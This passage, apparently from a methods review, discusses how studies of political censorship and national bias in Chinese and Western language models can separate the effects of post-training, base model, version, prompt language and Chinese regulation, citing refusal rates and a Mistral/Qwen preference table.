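The companies' own products differ by 16 points (26% versus 10%). Changing the post-training adds 12 points on either base model, and changing the base model adds 4 points under either post-training. If the rate in the last cell were 40%, the two effects would no longer be additive, and there would be no single correct way to divide the gap between post-training and base model.

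Few real panels come close to this. Pan and Xu's panel included Llama 2 and Llama2-uncensored, a version that others had retrained to refuse less. Neither refused more than 2.8% of the Chinese questions, so the retraining made little difference to refusals there. Post-training can still affect other political behaviour. Rozado moved models to chosen points on the political spectrum by fine-tuning them on modest amounts of politically slanted text.

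His experiments show what post-training can do, but they don't establish what any company did. Companies' retrained versions are also harder to interpret than experiments, because many start from a chat model and keep some of the first developer's post-training. Retraining can change capability too, so researchers need to measure it again for each version.

#### Successive versions

Comparing versions of one model family keeps the developer fixed. Yang and colleagues tested four generations of Alibaba's Qwen image-reading models. Refusals fell from the oldest generation to the newest, while answers that advanced the government's account became more common. Counting only refusals would have suggested that Qwen was becoming less censored.

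That is a useful warning about measurement, but it doesn't identify the cause. The models grew from 7 billion to 9 billion parameters, and the newest had a different architecture. A more capable model may simply produce a fluent answer where an older one failed to. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would make a cleaner comparison, because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by further post-training K3.

Researchers can also compare model versions from before and after a new law. In Pan and Xu's panel, the version of ChatGLM predated China's rules, which took effect in August 2023, and refused 10% of questions. The later Chinese models refused 32% to 60%, while the non-Chinese models changed little over the same period.

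This fits a legal explanation, but it relies on a single early model, and the later models came from other developers. ChatGLM also had academic origins, which might have made it more open anyway. A stronger test would track several Chinese developers from before the rules to after them and compare them with non-Chinese developers over the same months. If refusals rose sharply on the topics named in the rules, and only in Chinese models, that would be hard to explain any other way.

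#### Crossed languages

If every model answers every question in both languages, researchers can estimate the effects of language and origin separately. They can also see whether Chinese prompts change the answers of Chinese models more than those of other models. Pan and Xu did this for most of their models and found that each model refused more in Chinese, but the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much larger than the gap between languages. Chinese training text alone is therefore unlikely to explain the refusals.

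Results differ between tests, however. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) also reports two audits of commercial models, in which Chinese prompts produced more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions than English prompts. In Bladon and Bent's disputes between countries, Chinese prompts moved five of seven chat models towards China, which could easily be chance. Qwen moved the other way, from +2.91 to +1.92. In PowerBench, most models refused more in some languages than in others, but the order of the languages differed for almost every model. Researchers therefore can't use a language effect from one study to correct the results of another.

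Bladon and Bent went a step further with two models and changed the language of the scenario and the question separately.

| Scenario and question | Mistral's preference | Qwen's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Both in English | −3.02 | +3.09 |
| Chinese scenario, English question | −0.03 | +2.52 |
| English scenario, Chinese question | −1.09 | +2.40 |
| Both in Chinese | −0.07 | +1.86 |

They conclude that the scenario's language accounts for nearly all of the shift in Mistral's preference. That seems too strong, since changing only the question removed almost two-thirds of its preference against China. Either change alone has a large effect on Mistral, and making both adds nothing further. For Qwen, the combined effect is almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects.

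Translation is the main weakness of this design. A Chinese version may differ in tone as well as language, and Bladon and Bent had Claude, a US developer's model, write theirs. Hosted services can also add hidden instructions that depend on the user's language. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* therefore describes its result as a difference that users would see, without claiming to have isolated the effect of language.

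### Intention and law

None of these designs can show what a developer intended. Bladon and Bent point out that training a model to be helpful, or to refuse at the right times, could change its preferences between countries as a side effect. That change would look the same as the result of a deliberate policy.

Attributing a difference between models to a law requires evidence that the law exists, that it is enforced, and that it changed the models. For political censorship in China, the first two are well documented. The 2023 rules prohibit content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, and many services need a security assessment before release. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, 611 generative AI services had completed the mandatory registration by November 2025. Pan and Xu quote the regulator's account of a 2025 campaign,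 in which it credited named companies with getting better at blocking politically sensitive content.

This makes the law a credible explanation for refusals on censored topics, and a better one than weak capability or general caution. But Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish a causal link. Establishing one would require a record of what particular developers changed in their models to comply.

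The law is a much weaker explanation for broad political leanings. In Bladon and Bent's study, the four Chinese developers' chat models ranged from strongly favouring China to leaning slightly against it. The scenarios left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where legal pressure would matter most, so the study can't rule out a strong effect on those topics. It does show that a Chinese developer's model doesn't necessarily favour China in other disputes.

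The same standard should apply to developers everywhere. Anthropic has said publicly that its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, so if its models refuse such requests, that statement is evidence that it intended them to. Bladon and Bent cite no comparable statement about China from Meta, Google or Mistral, although post-training moved all three companies' models against China. Anyone who treats Qwen's shift towards China as proof of a deliberate policy would have to treat those three shifts the same way.
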